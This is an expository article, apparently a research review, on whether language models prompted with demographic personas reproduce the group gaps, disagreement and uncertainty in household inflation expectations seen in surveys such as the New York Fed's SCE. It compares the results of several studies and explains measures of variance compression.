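# Can language models reproduce demographic differences in people's uncertain expectations?

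## How surveys record expectations and how a model is made to answer them

A synthetic respondent is a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, told to answer a survey as a person of a given age, sex, income or education. Economists and political scientists use synthetic respondents to imitate populations that are slow and expensive to interview. Most of the direct tests on economic questions concern household inflation expectations. An expectation is a person's stated belief about a future quantity or event. Households' expectations about prices affect how much they save and borrow and what wages they ask for. Public surveys have collected these expectations for decades, so researchers can compare the models' answers with people's.

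A simulated population can match the average survey answer and still misrepresent the respondents. Respondents disagree with one another, rich and poor households give different answers on average, and some people are far less sure of their forecasts than others. Surveys record these features in different ways, and a model can reproduce one but not another.

### One question, two kinds of answer

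The New York Fed's *Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE)* is a monthly internet panel of about 1,200 household heads, who stay in it for up to a year. *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations* (Armantier, Topa and colleagues, 2017) describes its inflation question. Respondents first say whether they expect inflation or deflation over the next twelve months, then give their best guess of the rate, which is a point forecast. They also enter the percent chance that the rate will fall in each of ten ranges, from deflation of 12% or more to inflation of 12% or more. These entries, which must add up to 100, form a density forecast.

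Two invented respondents show what the second format adds. Both give a point forecast of 3%, then assign probabilities to the ranges as shown in the table below. The table omits the range for inflation of 12% or more and the three ranges for deflation of more than 4%, because both respondents give them zero.

| Rate over the next 12 months | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation of 8 to 12% | 0 | 10 |
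| Inflation of 4 to 8% | 10 | 20 |
| Inflation of 2 to 4% | 80 | 30 |
| Inflation of 0 to 2% | 10 | 20 |
| Deflation of 0 to 2% | 0 | 10 |
| Deflation of 2 to 4% | 0 | 10 |

Using the midpoint of each range, A's density has a mean of 3.1% and B's has a mean of 2.9%, so their central forecasts are close. But B gives a 20% chance that prices will fall, while A gives none. If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the middle half of A's density covers 1.25 percentage points and the middle half of B's covers 4.5. The New York Fed's economists fit a smooth curve to each person's entries and measure that person's uncertainty by this same distance, from the first quartile to the third. Disagreement, the spread of point forecasts across people, is a separate measure, because people who all forecast 3% could each be unsure, and people split between 1% and 9% could each be certain.

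The New York Fed calculates its headline figure by taking the mean of each respondent's density and then the median of those means. In September 2026 the figure for inflation over the year ahead was 3.9%, up from 3.6% in August and the highest since May 2023, according to Reuters' *NY Fed September survey finds public expecting more near-term inflation* (2026).

People's inflation forecasts differ depending on whether they give a single number (a point forecast) or assign probabilities to ranges (a density). The review *What Do the Data Tell Us About Inflation Expectations?* (D'Acunto, Malmendier and Weber, 2022) compares the two formats in SCE data from 2013 to 2021. Point forecasts averaged about 2 percentage points higher than the means of the densities, and their standard deviation across people was about 5 points larger. One likely reason is that the ranges are centred on zero and narrowest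 near it, which may lead respondents to infer that small values are the plausible ones. People who type in a single number see no such ranges. A comparison between a model and people therefore has to use the same format for both, or the format will cause part of the difference.

Percent-chance questions are fairly recent in economics. Earlier surveys mostly offered verbal options such as "fairly likely", which two people can understand differently. Armantier and colleagues credit the economist Charles Manski with leading the change during the 1990s, when he and others showed that ordinary respondents are willing and able to state probabilities with some guidance. Answers on a fixed numerical scale are comparable between people and predict outcomes better than verbal answers.

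Two other surveys appear repeatedly in work on language models. The University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers, which began in 1946, reach about 500 people a month and ask how much "prices in general" will change. This wording leads some respondents to think of particular things they buy and to give more extreme answers. Michigan's interviewers also query any answer above 5%. The Bank of England's quarterly Inflation Attitudes Survey asks British respondents how prices have changed over the past year and how they will change, and respondents pick one range from a list for each question. Neither survey's inflation question yields a density forecast, so the answers don't show how unsure a person is.

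### How far people disagree, and which groups expect more

Households disagree about future inflation much more than professional forecasters do. D'Acunto and colleagues found that between 2013 and 2021, the middle half of SCE respondents consistently spanned about 3 percentage points, while the middle half of professional forecasters usually spanned less than half a point. They measured the household span from density means, which lie closer together than point forecasts. Households also expected higher inflation, around 4% on average against 2% for the professionals. A minority of households with very high expectations pulled the household mean about a point above the median, while the professionals' mean and median coincided.

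Events can move parts of the distribution of household inflation forecasts by different amounts or in different directions. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, the 25th percentile fell while the 75th rose. Armantier, Koşar and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Stylized Facts About Inflation Expectations During the 2021-23 Inflation Surge* that the share of respondents expecting inflation above 5% in the coming year rose by roughly 40 percentage points from trough to peak. In forecasts of the one-year inflation rate three years ahead, the centre of the distribution moved much less, but the share expecting deflation rose from 9.5% in April 2021 to about 26% in August 2022. A simulation that tracked only the median would have missed almost all of this rise in deflation expectations.

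Some of the disagreement follows demographic lines. The difference between the average answers of two groups is a group gap, and in the SCE data that D’Acunto and colleagues examined the main ones were these:

- **Income.** Respondents earning under $50,000 a year expected inflation about 1 percentage point higher than those earning over $100,000.
- **Education.** Before the pandemic, college graduates expected about 3%, and people who had never attended college about 4% in most months.
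- **Sex.** Women expected higher inflation than men, a result that economists have reported across surveys and countries since 1981.
- **Age.** People under 40 tended to expect less inflation than people over 60.

These gaps overlap, but none fully explains another. Reiche (2024) found that the gap between women and men shrinks with age, income and education, but that even together these close it only at very high values. The pattern extends beyond inflation. *Socioeconomic Status and Macroeconomic Expectations* (Das, Kuhnen and Nagel, 2020) showed that people with higher incomes or more education are more optimistic about business conditions, unemployment and the stock market. The difference narrows during recessions. It arises because people with lower incomes or less education are too pessimistic compared with professional forecasts and the historical record, not because those with higher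 incomes or more education are too optimistic.

A 1-point gap between income groups is small compared with the 3-point range that covers the middle half of all households. Two people in the same income bracket often differ by more than the bracket averages do, so most of the variation a simulation has to reproduce is within groups. Similarly, D'Acunto and colleagues cite Dutch panel data in which stable individual characteristics account for much of the variation between people.

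The group comparisons above don't show which groups are less certain, because they compare averages, and an average carries no information about the width of the densities behind it. The average for people without a college education moves around more from month to month, but this doesn't establish that they are less sure of their forecasts, since there are fewer of them in the sample and a smaller group's average varies more. Widths are also hard to compare because people who are not at ease with probabilities may enter figures that do not match what they believe, and ease with probabilities is likely to vary with education and income. Comerford's *Response Bias in Survey Measures of Expectations* used numeracy data and coherence tests for 117,000 SCE respondents and found non-negligible reporting bias in the density forecasts, along with selective nonresponse. A simple verbal question in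 the same survey had neither problem. The density forecast is the only one of these formats that shows individual uncertainty, but a difference in width between two groups may partly reflect a difference in numeracy.

### Why people disagree

If all households had the same information and used it correctly, they would give the same forecast. Explanations of disagreement therefore start from differences in what people see, remember and can work out.

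The best-documented influence on households' inflation expectations is the price of groceries. Shoppers notice the prices of things they buy often and give more weight to increases than to cuts, which helps explain why household forecasts run high. *Gender Roles and the Gender Expectations Gap* (D'Acunto, Malmendier and Weber, 2020) combined data on inflation expectations with data on who does the grocery shopping in each household, and found that the gap between women's and men's expectations closely follows how they divide the shopping. The gap also appears between men and women living in the same home, so differences in household income or wealth cannot explain it.

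Differences in the prices women and men see when shopping probably don't fully explain why their answers about inflation differ. *The Inflation Illusion* reports a regression from New Zealand in which women put past food inflation 6 percentage points higher than men did, after controlling for shopping frequency, which was about the same for both sexes. However, the result concerns perceived food prices, not forecasts of general inflation, and shopping frequency is a rough measure of which prices people see.

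People who lived through the high inflation of the 1970s kept expecting high inflation for years afterwards. This produces lasting differences between generations and fits the age gap in the SCE. D'Acunto and colleagues note that even members of the Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates show this effect.

Ability also affects the accuracy of people's expectations. Weber has presented results for Finnish men using test scores from military records. The lowest-scoring men's inflation expectations missed actual inflation by about 4.5 percentage points on average, and the error fell steadily as scores rose, an effect unrelated to income and education. Attention is a related explanation. In some economic models people update their information only occasionally, and in others they receive it with noise, so people have different information about the economy at any given time.

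People may also explain the same events differently. In June 2023, the New York Fed asked respondents what had caused the recent surge in inflation. Those who expected low or moderate inflation three years ahead put supply-chain trouble, worker shortages and shutdowns at the top, while those who expected more than 5% put government spending first.

A standard demographic profile includes hardly any of this. It usually leaves out numeracy, attention and beliefs about causes. Age is a fair guide to the inflation a person has lived through, and sex and income are weaker guides to the prices they notice.

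### Prompting a model to answer as a person

Researchers normally give a model a demographic profile in a persona prompt, which instructs it to answer as a person with stated characteristics. One prompt in *Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models* (Zarifhonarvar, 2025) begins "You are a 45-year-old male" and goes on to describe a married Californian with a degree and an income between $50,000 and $100,000. The survey question follows, and researchers treat the model's reply as that person's answer.

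To build a whole sample, the researcher repeats this with different profiles, usually copied from real participants so that the mix of ages, incomes and other traits matches theirs. Zarifhonarvar used the records of 7,580 SCE participants and asked seven models the questions, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because a model can give a single number or a set of probabilities, this method can in principle test both disagreement across personas and uncertainty within each one.

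Prompts can include more than demographics. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) simulated the Bank of England's survey with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model whose training data ended in September 2021, before the British inflation surge. Each prompt began with a profile giving sex, age, region, social class, work, income, education and housing. It then listed recent price rises, such as 17% for food and 88% for energy, to stand in for what a British household would have noticed by February 2023. It ended with the survey's list of ranges, shuffled for each respondent because models are sensitive to the order of options. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tests current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and also supplies each household's own past behaviour and answers, which makes the task closer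 to forecasting a known person's next reply than to simulating a person from a profile.

The method dates from 2023, when Lisa Argyle and colleagues published *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, thousands of short backstories drawn from real participants in large American surveys, and compared its answers with the participants' own. They studied political attitudes and voting, not economic expectations.

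One technical setting, the sampling temperature, affects how varied the answers come out. A language model produces text in small pieces, and at each step computes a score *z* for every piece that could come next. The software then picks piece *i* with probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model would choose among three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At 0.5 these become 78%, 20% and 2%, and as the temperature approaches zero the model gives the first answer every time. At 1.5 they flatten to 52%, 33% and 16%.

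Answers in a synthetic sample can vary because the personas differ, or because the software picks at random and so gives one persona different answers on different runs. Both widen the overall distribution, but only the first kind of variation reflects the characteristics in the prompt. Anesti and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.5, tuning the model on the November 2022 survey and testing it mainly on the February 2023 survey. The tuned model matched the overall distribution of human answers quite well, but each simulated respondent only weakly matched the real person behind the profile.

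There are three views on whether persona prompts can reproduce the disagreement within groups, the gaps between groups and the uncertainty of individuals, or only the right averages. The first, held by Zarifhonarvar, is that demographic prompts produce varied answers that resemble the patterns in household surveys. The second is that a simulated population is effectively one respondent repeated, because the model gives much the same answers whichever persona it receives. The third is that synthetic respondents vary less than the people they represent, a tendency called compression, but that the groups with the most internal disagreement in real surveys also have the most in the simulation.

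## What a simulated population has to match

The three views concern different features of the answers. Two researchers can disagree about whether persona prompts work and both be right about the same data, because the one who reports success may have checked the average and the one who reports failure may have checked the spread. A simulated population has to match five features: the overall average, group gaps, disagreement within groups, group differences in spread (whether one group's members disagree more than another's), and individual uncertainty.

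A model that answers 4% for every persona may match the average, but it produces no gap between groups. If it answers 5% for every low-income persona and 3% for every high-income one, it may also match the gap, but personas in the same group never disagree. Adding the same random scatter to both groups would create disagreement, but if low-income people disagree among themselves more than high-income people do, the simulation would still miss that difference. These are all properties of point forecasts, so matching them doesn't constrain the width of each persona's density.

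A model can get some features of the differences between groups right and others wrong. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) separately checks the order of the groups, the level of their averages and the size of the differences between them. The size check divides the standard deviation of the model's group averages by that of the human group averages. For one outcome, all four models made the differences between age groups too small and those between education groups too large.

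Disagreement in people's expectations is informative because it affects how monetary policy reaches the economy, and its level changes with inflation. Goldfayn Frank (2026) made this point when discussing a paper on simulated expectations at a European Central Bank conference, objecting to the view that low variance in synthetic answers is an advantage. Some researchers hold that view because low variance looks like less noise. Low variance does make the average of a synthetic sample more precise, but only as an estimate of the model's average, which may differ from the population's.

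### How gaps and disagreement add up

The law of total variance connects group gaps with disagreement inside groups. For a forecast *Y* and a group *G*,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G]).

The first term on the right is the average variance within groups, and the second is the variance of the group averages. The second term divided by the total is the share of variance that group membership explains, usually written R².

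If two equally large groups have average forecasts of 3% and 5%, with a standard deviation of 4 points within each group, the variance within groups is 4² = 16. Each group's average is 1 point from the overall average of 4%, so the variance between groups is 1. Group membership therefore explains 1/17 of the total variance, or about 6%. The share is similar in real surveys. *Representative Agents in Disguise* (Rillo, 2025) found that age, education, income and sex together explained 4.1% of the variance in SCE point forecasts of one-year inflation from 2013 to 2024.

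Now suppose a synthetic sample has the same two averages but a standard deviation of only 0.5 within each group. Its total variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

| | People | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 3% and 5% | 3% and 5% |
| Standard deviation within each group | 4 | 0.5 |
| Total variance | 17 | 1.25 |
| SD ratio | – | 0.27 |
| Variance explained by group | 6% | 80% |

The synthetic sample matches the averages and the gap exactly, but forecasts vary too little within each group. If forecasts within each group follow a bell curve, a random person from the 3% group gives a higher forecast than a random person from the 5% group about 36% of the time. In the synthetic sample, this happens about 0.2% of the time. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reduction of real variety to "simplified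 typological structures" in social survey data on subjects such as health, marriage and attitudes.

Group membership can explain too much for two reasons: the model may have lost variation within groups, or it may have exaggerated the differences between them. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, separate the two by expressing the explained variance in units of human variance:

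absolute explained variance = R² × Var(model) / Var(human).

In the example this gives 0.80 × 1.25/17 = 0.06, the same as for people, so the only fault is the lost variation within groups. Suchecki and Florès found both exaggerated differences between groups and too little variation within them when they tested two models on European attitude questions, which were not about economic expectations. A detailed persona explained 70% and 73% of the variance in the models' answers, against 19% for people. Divided by the total human variance, the explained variance was 0.62 and 0.47, against 0.19 for people. For one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two faults nearly cancelled in the total variance, which was 87% of the human figure. The SD ratio alone, about 0.93, would therefore have shown little sign of either fault.

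Changes over time can hide a lack of disagreement in the same way. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) compares synthetic and real finance chiefs on a 100-point scale of economic optimism. With all quarters pooled, the standard deviations were similar, at 16.2 for the model and 17.6 for the survey. Within a typical quarter, they were 12.3 and 16.5. The model's average moved more from quarter to quarter than the survey's, which offset most of this gap in the pooled figures. Researchers therefore need to measure disagreement within a single survey round.

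### Adding each person's uncertainty

Suppose that everyone in the two human groups also gives a density forecast, centred on their point forecast and with a standard deviation of 3. Averaging all these densities produces one density for the population, and the law of total variance applies again:

variance of the averaged density = variance of the point forecasts + average variance of the individual densities = 17 + 9 = 26.

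Different populations can produce the same total variance of 26. If everyone expected 4% and gave a density with a standard deviation of 5.1, the averaged density would also have a variance of about 26, even though nobody disagreed. Researchers therefore have to measure the width of each persona's density before averaging a model's densities and comparing them with people's. A model might also answer a question about one person's uncertainty with the range of forecasts that similar people give. In the example, each persona's density would then have a variance of 16, while people's own densities have a variance of 9.

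Economists sometimes use disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty, and some evidence supports this. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) reports that among professional forecasters in the euro area between 1999 and 2013, measured uncertainty tended to be higher when forecasters disagreed more. But disagreement and uncertainty can rise and fall together over time and still differ in size, and we can't tell from this pattern which people are unsure.

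### Other measures and what each one misses

The SD ratio is the most common measure of compression. Ziaei (2026) points out in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* that a ratio of 0.5 means the model has kept only a quarter of the variance, a greater loss than the ratio suggests. The ratio doesn't measure the centre or shape of a distribution. For inflation, it also depends on how researchers handle extreme answers. At least one SCE respondent forecast 11,200%, and Rillo capped the top and bottom 1% of answers to stop such entries from dominating the human SD.

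**Total variation distance** compares the shares of answers, or the probabilities, in each range:

TV = ½ Σ_b |p_b − q_b|,

where *p_b* is the human share in range *b* and *q_b* is the model's. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Huang and colleagues apply it to each household's own density forecast. It ignores how far apart the ranges are. If a person puts all the probability on inflation of 2 to 4%, a model scores 1 whether it puts everything on 4 to 8% or everything on 12% and above.

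**Wasserstein distance** takes account of how far apart the answers are:

W₁ = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx,

where *F(x)* and *G(x)* are the shares of human and model answers at or below *x*. It equals the smallest average distance, in percentage points, by which one would have to move the answers to turn one distribution into the other. However, it mixes errors in the average with errors in the spread. In the two-group example, again with bell curves, the distance within each group is about 2.8 points. A model with exactly the right spread whose answers were all 2.8 points too high would get the same score. Ziaei's results on the World Values Survey, an international survey of social values, show that the two errors can move in opposite directions. Training one model on survey answers improved its Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55 while its SD ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50.

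**The share of answers far from the most common one** is easier to picture:

S = (number of answers with |y_i − m| > c) / n,

where *m* is the most common answer from that source, *c* is a chosen cut-off and *n* is the number of answers. Dalloul and Pfeifer use a cut-off of 3 percentage points in Towards Data Science's *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (2026), and put the share at 44% to 70% in three human surveys of inflation expectations. In the two-group example it would be about 47% for people and 1% for the synthetic sample. A few absurd answers can't dominate this measure, but it treats an answer 4 points away the same as one 40 points away. Because it starts from each source's own most common answer, a model centred on the wrong number can still have the right share.

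**Relative spread** is designed for group differences in spread. It divides a group's standard deviation by the weighted average for the same source:

D_g = SD_g / Σ_k w_k SD_k,

where *w_k* is group *k*'s share of the human sample. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gives an example in which two human groups have standard deviations of 3 and 2, and a model's have 1.5 and 1. The raw difference between the groups is half as large in the model, but only because the model shrank both groups by half. If the groups are equal in size, the relative spreads are 1.2 and 0.8 in both sources. This measure removes overall compression entirely, so a model that kept almost none of the human variation could still score perfectly. It is informative only alongside the SD ratio.

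### Matching people one by one

Individual-level correlation compares synthetic and real answers person by person to test whether each synthetic respondent resembles the real person behind the profile. None of the population measures requires this resemblance. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows that if a researcher shuffles a model's answers to a question among the personas, the average and the spread stay the same, even though each answer now belongs to the wrong person. Shuffling only within groups would also preserve the gaps between groups. The correlation has to be calculated separately for each question, because across many questions a model can score well just by predicting which questions get high answers from everyone.

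A simulated population can correlate more strongly with real people while matching their distribution less well. If a simulation has the right average for each of the two groups and the right within-group standard deviation of 4, but its variation within groups is unrelated to the particular people, its expected correlation with them is 1/17, or 0.06. The compressed sample, with a within-group standard deviation of 0.5, has an expected correlation of 1/√(17 × 1.25), or 0.22. Its correlation is higher because the best guess about someone known only by their group is the group's average, and scatter around that average makes the guess worse.

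Any method that aims for the best single guess will therefore produce answers that vary less than people's do. Ziaei estimates that an ideal predictor of this kind, given the personas in that study, would have an SD ratio of about 0.31. Powdthavee found that ordinary regressions trained on real answers also compressed the spread of life satisfaction. Some of the compression may come from the task, since Powdthavee's prompt asked for the answer each person would "most likely" give. But the task can't explain all of it, because the answers from Ziaei's most accurate model for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya varied even less than the ideal predictor's would.

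Xie and colleagues argue that the right standard is the population pattern, because surveys exist to estimate facts about populations. That is reasonable for replacing a poll, but anyone who wants to predict a particular person's answer also needs the individual correlation.

No model could reach a correlation of 1, because people give different answers when asked the same question twice. If a share ρ of the variance in human answers is stable and the rest is unpredictable noise, the highest possible R² is ρ and the highest possible correlation is √ρ. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Ahn and colleagues estimated it from about 2,000 people who answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. The stable share was 61%, which caps the correlation at 0.78.

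Those questions were not about inflation, and the nearest figure for the SCE comes from Rillo, who found that each respondent's own average across the months explained 47% of the variance in one-year inflation forecasts. This is only a rough guide to the ceiling, because the unexplained variance includes real changes of mind as well as noise, and an average of at most twelve answers also captures some noise. Still, demographics explain far less, at 4.1%. A model that predicted forecasts from those demographics as accurately as Rillo's regression does would reach a correlation of only about 0.20.

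How closely a model can match group averages is also limited, because surveys interview samples. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) puts the highest possible correlation with surveyed national averages at about 0.90. Sampling noise also inflates the differences between surveyed averages, which makes a model seem to understate those differences more than it does. In a monthly survey of inflation expectations with 400 people in each of two income groups and a standard deviation of 11 points, roughly what Rillo reports for the SCE, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.8 points. A true gap of 1 point could easily come out as 0 or 2 in a given month, so a fair test of group gaps has to pool many months of answers.

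## The case that demographic prompts reproduce group differences

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people's circumstances affect what they write about prices. Someone who struggles to pay for the weekly shop describes inflation differently from someone with savings and no mortgage. During training, a model predicts the next word better if it learns this connection between writers' circumstances and their views. A demographic prompt then uses what the model has already learned to steer it towards the kind of writer who fits the profile, and the answers differ as the real groups' answers do. Zarifhonarvar similarly describes personas as prompts that change which parts of its knowledge a model draws on.

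If this account is right, gaps between groups should appear even when the prompt doesn't mention those gaps. They should also arise for the same reasons as in people, and so extend to events after the model's training data ended.

There is some evidence that models and people answer as they do for the same reasons. Anesti and colleagues varied the price rises listed in their prompts to GPT-3.5, one category at a time. Food and restaurants make up 17% of the British price index, so an extra point of inflation in that category adds about 0.17 points to the total. The same extra point added 0.68 points to the inflation rate that the model's personas reported, four times as much. British households also overreact to food prices, by a factor of nearly two in the survey averages from 2002 to 2021. The model's answers were less consistent for other goods. They barely moved as inflation in those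 goods went from zero to 2%, then rose roughly in line with it.

Details from the profile also appear in models' explanations. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, had GPT-4.1 explain each forecast before giving a number. The explanations mentioned prices the persona had personally noticed, such as groceries, petrol or rent, in 30% of answers set in the second quarter of 2018, when inflation was low, and in 54% of those set in late 2022. One persona remarked that Florida kept getting more expensive. Such remarks show that the model can write in character, but its forecasts may not depend on them.

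### Group gaps among simulated Americans

The broadest comparison of group gaps comes from Zarifhonarvar's April 2025 experiment with seven models. Each persona first gave density forecasts of inflation one and three years ahead. Zarifhonarvar then randomly assigned each persona to one of ten groups. A control group received no information, another received an irrelevant fact about population growth, and the other eight received information about interest rates, inflation or mortgage rates. Every persona then gave point forecasts.

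The table below shows the gaps in four models' one-year density forecasts, in percentage points. The column for people gives approximate SCE gaps from before the pandemic or from 2013 to 2021, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Gap | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $50,000 minus over $100,000 | about +1 | +0.67 | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
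| High school minus college | about +1 | +0.83 | +0.25 | −0.06 | +0.13 |
| Women minus men | positive | +0.17 | +0.07 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Aged 65 and over minus 25–34 | positive | +0.14 | +0.15 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results support the case well. All four of its gaps run in the same direction as people's, and its income and education gaps are at least two-thirds as large. GPT-4.1's gaps also run in the right direction, but those for income and education are only about a quarter as large as people's. Llama's gaps all run in the wrong direction, and DeepSeek shows almost no gap except for education. All four models were trained on human writing, so such training alone doesn't guarantee realistic gaps.

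Llama's ordering of the income groups also depended on the question format, as it was wrong when the model gave probabilities but correct when it gave a single number. In Zarifhonarvar's regression on the point forecasts, which held each persona's earlier density forecast fixed, Llama's personas with incomes over $100,000 expected 0.11 points less inflation than those under $50,000. Llama's earlier answers had almost no influence on its later ones, so this is close to the whole gap between the two groups' point forecasts. If the model had a stable picture of how income affects beliefs, the order should not change with the format.

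### Group gaps after the training data ended

Anesti and colleagues ran a stricter test, because GPT-3.5's training data could not have included information about the February 2023 survey round they used for comparison. Newer models would have made the test unreliable. When the researchers removed the price information from the prompt, the perceived inflation rate in OpenAI models' answers rose by about 3 percentage points for each year later that a model was released, even among models with the same official training cut-off. They suspect that later training on user feedback had introduced newer information.

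To measure the gaps, they ran the same regression on the human and synthetic answers. Each figure below is a group's difference from the reference group in expected inflation over the next year, in percentage points, holding the other traits in the regression fixed. The language model's temperature was 0.

| Group | Reference group | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income £10,000–£19,999 | Under £10,000 | −0.54 | −0.41 |
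| Income £20,000–£34,999 | Under £10,000 | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Income £35,000–£44,999 | Under £10,000 | −1.14 | −0.83 |
| Income over £45,000 | Under £10,000 | −1.18 | −0.85 |
| Skilled working class | Working class | −0.90 | −0.20 |
| Lower middle class | Working class | −0.84 | −0.67 |
| Upper middle class | Working class | −0.99 | −1.18 |
| Private renter | Council tenant | −0.15 | −0.79 |
| Owner with mortgage | Council tenant | −0.29 | −0.87 |
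| Outright owner | Council tenant | +0.49 | −0.41 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 16–24 | +2.35 | −0.14 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 16–24 | +2.09 | −0.05 |
| Aged 65–75 | Aged 16–24 | +1.16 | −0.22 |

The income results are the best evidence that demographic prompts reproduce group differences. Expectations fall steadily as income rises in both the survey and the model's answers, and the model's gaps are 70% to 93% as large as the human ones. Social class also matches fairly well, apart from the skilled working class. Anesti and colleagues count housing tenure as a success too, because private renters, mortgage holders and outright owners come in the same order in both sources. But the model puts all three well below council tenants, while the survey shows no statistically significant difference between council tenants and any of the three.

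The model fails most clearly on age. In the survey, every older group expects more inflation than people aged 16 to 24, but the model shows almost no difference, even though the prompts state each persona's age. The mismatch is larger for perceived inflation, the rate at which respondents think prices rose over the past year. People aged 55 to 64 put it 5 points higher than the youngest group did, the largest demographic gap in the survey, while the model's personas of that age put it 0.4 points lower. Anesti and colleagues suggest that the human gap reflects older people's memories of high inflation.

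The variance calculation from the previous section shows that the model produces about the right amount of variation between demographic groups. Demographic traits explain 14% of the variance in the model's expected inflation and 3% of the variance in people's. But the model's total variance is only about 19% of the human total, so the variance its traits explain equals 0.14 × 0.19, or about 2.7%, of human variance, which is close to the human 3%. The model still puts too much of the variation between groups on housing and too little on age. Most of the variation it lacks is among people with the same traits.

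### Averages and reactions to news

Wu and colleagues instead test whether simulated households have realistic average expectations and revise them realistically when they receive information. They used 200 SCE profiles to repeat an experiment by the economist Michael Weber and others, who surveyed American households in ten rounds between 2018 and 2023, typically with 15,000 to 20,000 people in each. They told GPT-4.1 to answer as of the survey date and ignore later events. Each persona gave a density forecast and then received either no information or one of three facts: the latest inflation rate, the Federal Reserve's 2% target or the Federal Reserve's inflation forecast. It then gave a point forecast.

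The simulated medians rose and fell with those in the SCE. A line fitted through the survey rounds has a slope of 1.05 and an intercept of −0.86, so when the SCE median was 4%, the simulated one was typically about 3.3%. Over the longer period from 1990 to 2023, the correlation between the simulated and Michigan survey averages was 0.84.

To measure reactions to the information, Wu and colleagues estimated

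new forecast = α + δ_j + (β + γ_j) × earlier forecast,

where *j* is the fact a persona received, and δ_j and γ_j are zero for the control group. The ratio γ_j/β shows how much the fact weakened the link between the earlier and the new forecast. At −1, personas dropped their earlier view entirely, and at 0 they relied on it as much as the control group did. In the original experiment, people relied much less on their earlier views after receiving a fact when inflation was low, but hardly changed when it was high, probably because they were already following the news. The simulation showed the same pattern. Its ratios had correlations of 0.73 to 0.92 with the inflation rate, against 0.13 to 0.87 for people.

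Across survey rounds, the model's ratios correlated with people's at 0.62 for the latest inflation rate, 0.71 for the target and −0.24 for the Federal Reserve's forecast. Wu and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to noise in the human survey. They may be right, but only six rounds included the forecast, which is too few to tell noise from a real difference.

All ten rounds also took place before GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. To check the date instruction, Wu and colleagues asked the personas about famous events. None said they knew of the September 11 attacks when the date was set to August 2001, and all did when it was set to October 2001. This shows that the model can answer as if an event hadn't happened yet, but its forecasts may still reflect training data about later inflation.

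More importantly, Wu and colleagues compare medians, averages and reactions to news, but not the gaps between demographic groups. A simulation that used one typical American 200 times could get the median and the reactions right, so these results don't depend on differences between personas.

Zarifhonarvar's models reacted to news less realistically. They responded most to information about inflation, particularly official projections, while American households in an earlier experiment responded more to mortgage rates. The regression implies that personas given the current inflation rate and the Federal Reserve's projections put 81% to 99% of the weight on that information in their next forecast, depending on the model. Most of the disagreement among personas disappears if nearly all of them adopt the same official number.

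### How much the answers vary

Zarifhonarvar's personas disagreed very little even without any news. In a second experiment, on how central banks word their announcements, a control group of 500 personas gave point forecasts without receiving any information. The standard deviation of their one-year forecasts was 0.23 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.46 for Llama, against about 11 for SCE respondents. A few extreme answers inflate the human figure, but a large gap remains when comparing only the middle half of each group. If GPT-4.1's answers follow a bell curve, their middle half spans about 0.3 points, while the middle half of SCE respondents spans about 3 even when measured from density means.

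In the main experiment, point forecasts after the information stage had standard deviations between 0.30 and 0.58 for six of the seven models. The standard deviation for the seventh, DeepSeek-V3, was 37, but it was only 1.16 in a smaller run at the model's default temperature, so a few absurd answers probably explain the larger number. Zarifhonarvar concludes that open-source models disagree more than proprietary ones. That conclusion depends almost entirely on DeepSeek, because the standard deviation for Llama, the other open-source model, was 0.55, the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

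The paper also reports standard deviations of 2.3 to 4.5 for the density forecasts, but these probably measure the width of each persona's own density rather than disagreement between personas. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation is 4.39 before the information, 0.40 after it and 0.24 for the change between the two. If 4.39 were the spread of the personas' central forecasts, the standard deviation of the changes would have to be at least 4.39 − 0.40 = 3.99, well above the reported 0.24.

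Anesti and colleagues found much more variation. At a temperature of 0, the SD ratio for February 2023 was 0.77 for perceived inflation, 0.43 for inflation expected over the next year and 0.37 for expectations five years ahead. Perceived inflation may have come closest partly because the prompt listed recent price rises. However, some of the variation doesn't come from the personas, because the answer options were shuffled and two identical personas could give different answers. The traits in the regression explain only 6% of the variance in the model's perceived inflation. Part of the rest probably comes from the order of the options and from combinations of traits that the regression doesn't capture.

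A higher temperature widens the distribution further. At 1.5, the SD ratio rises to 1.02 for perceived inflation and 0.63 for expected inflation, and the averages move closer to the human ones. But each respondent's answers make less sense as coming from one person. The table shows correlations between two answers from the same respondent.

| Pair of answers | People | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1.5 |
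|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived inflation and one-year expectation | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| One-year and two-year expectations | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| One-year and five-year expectations | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
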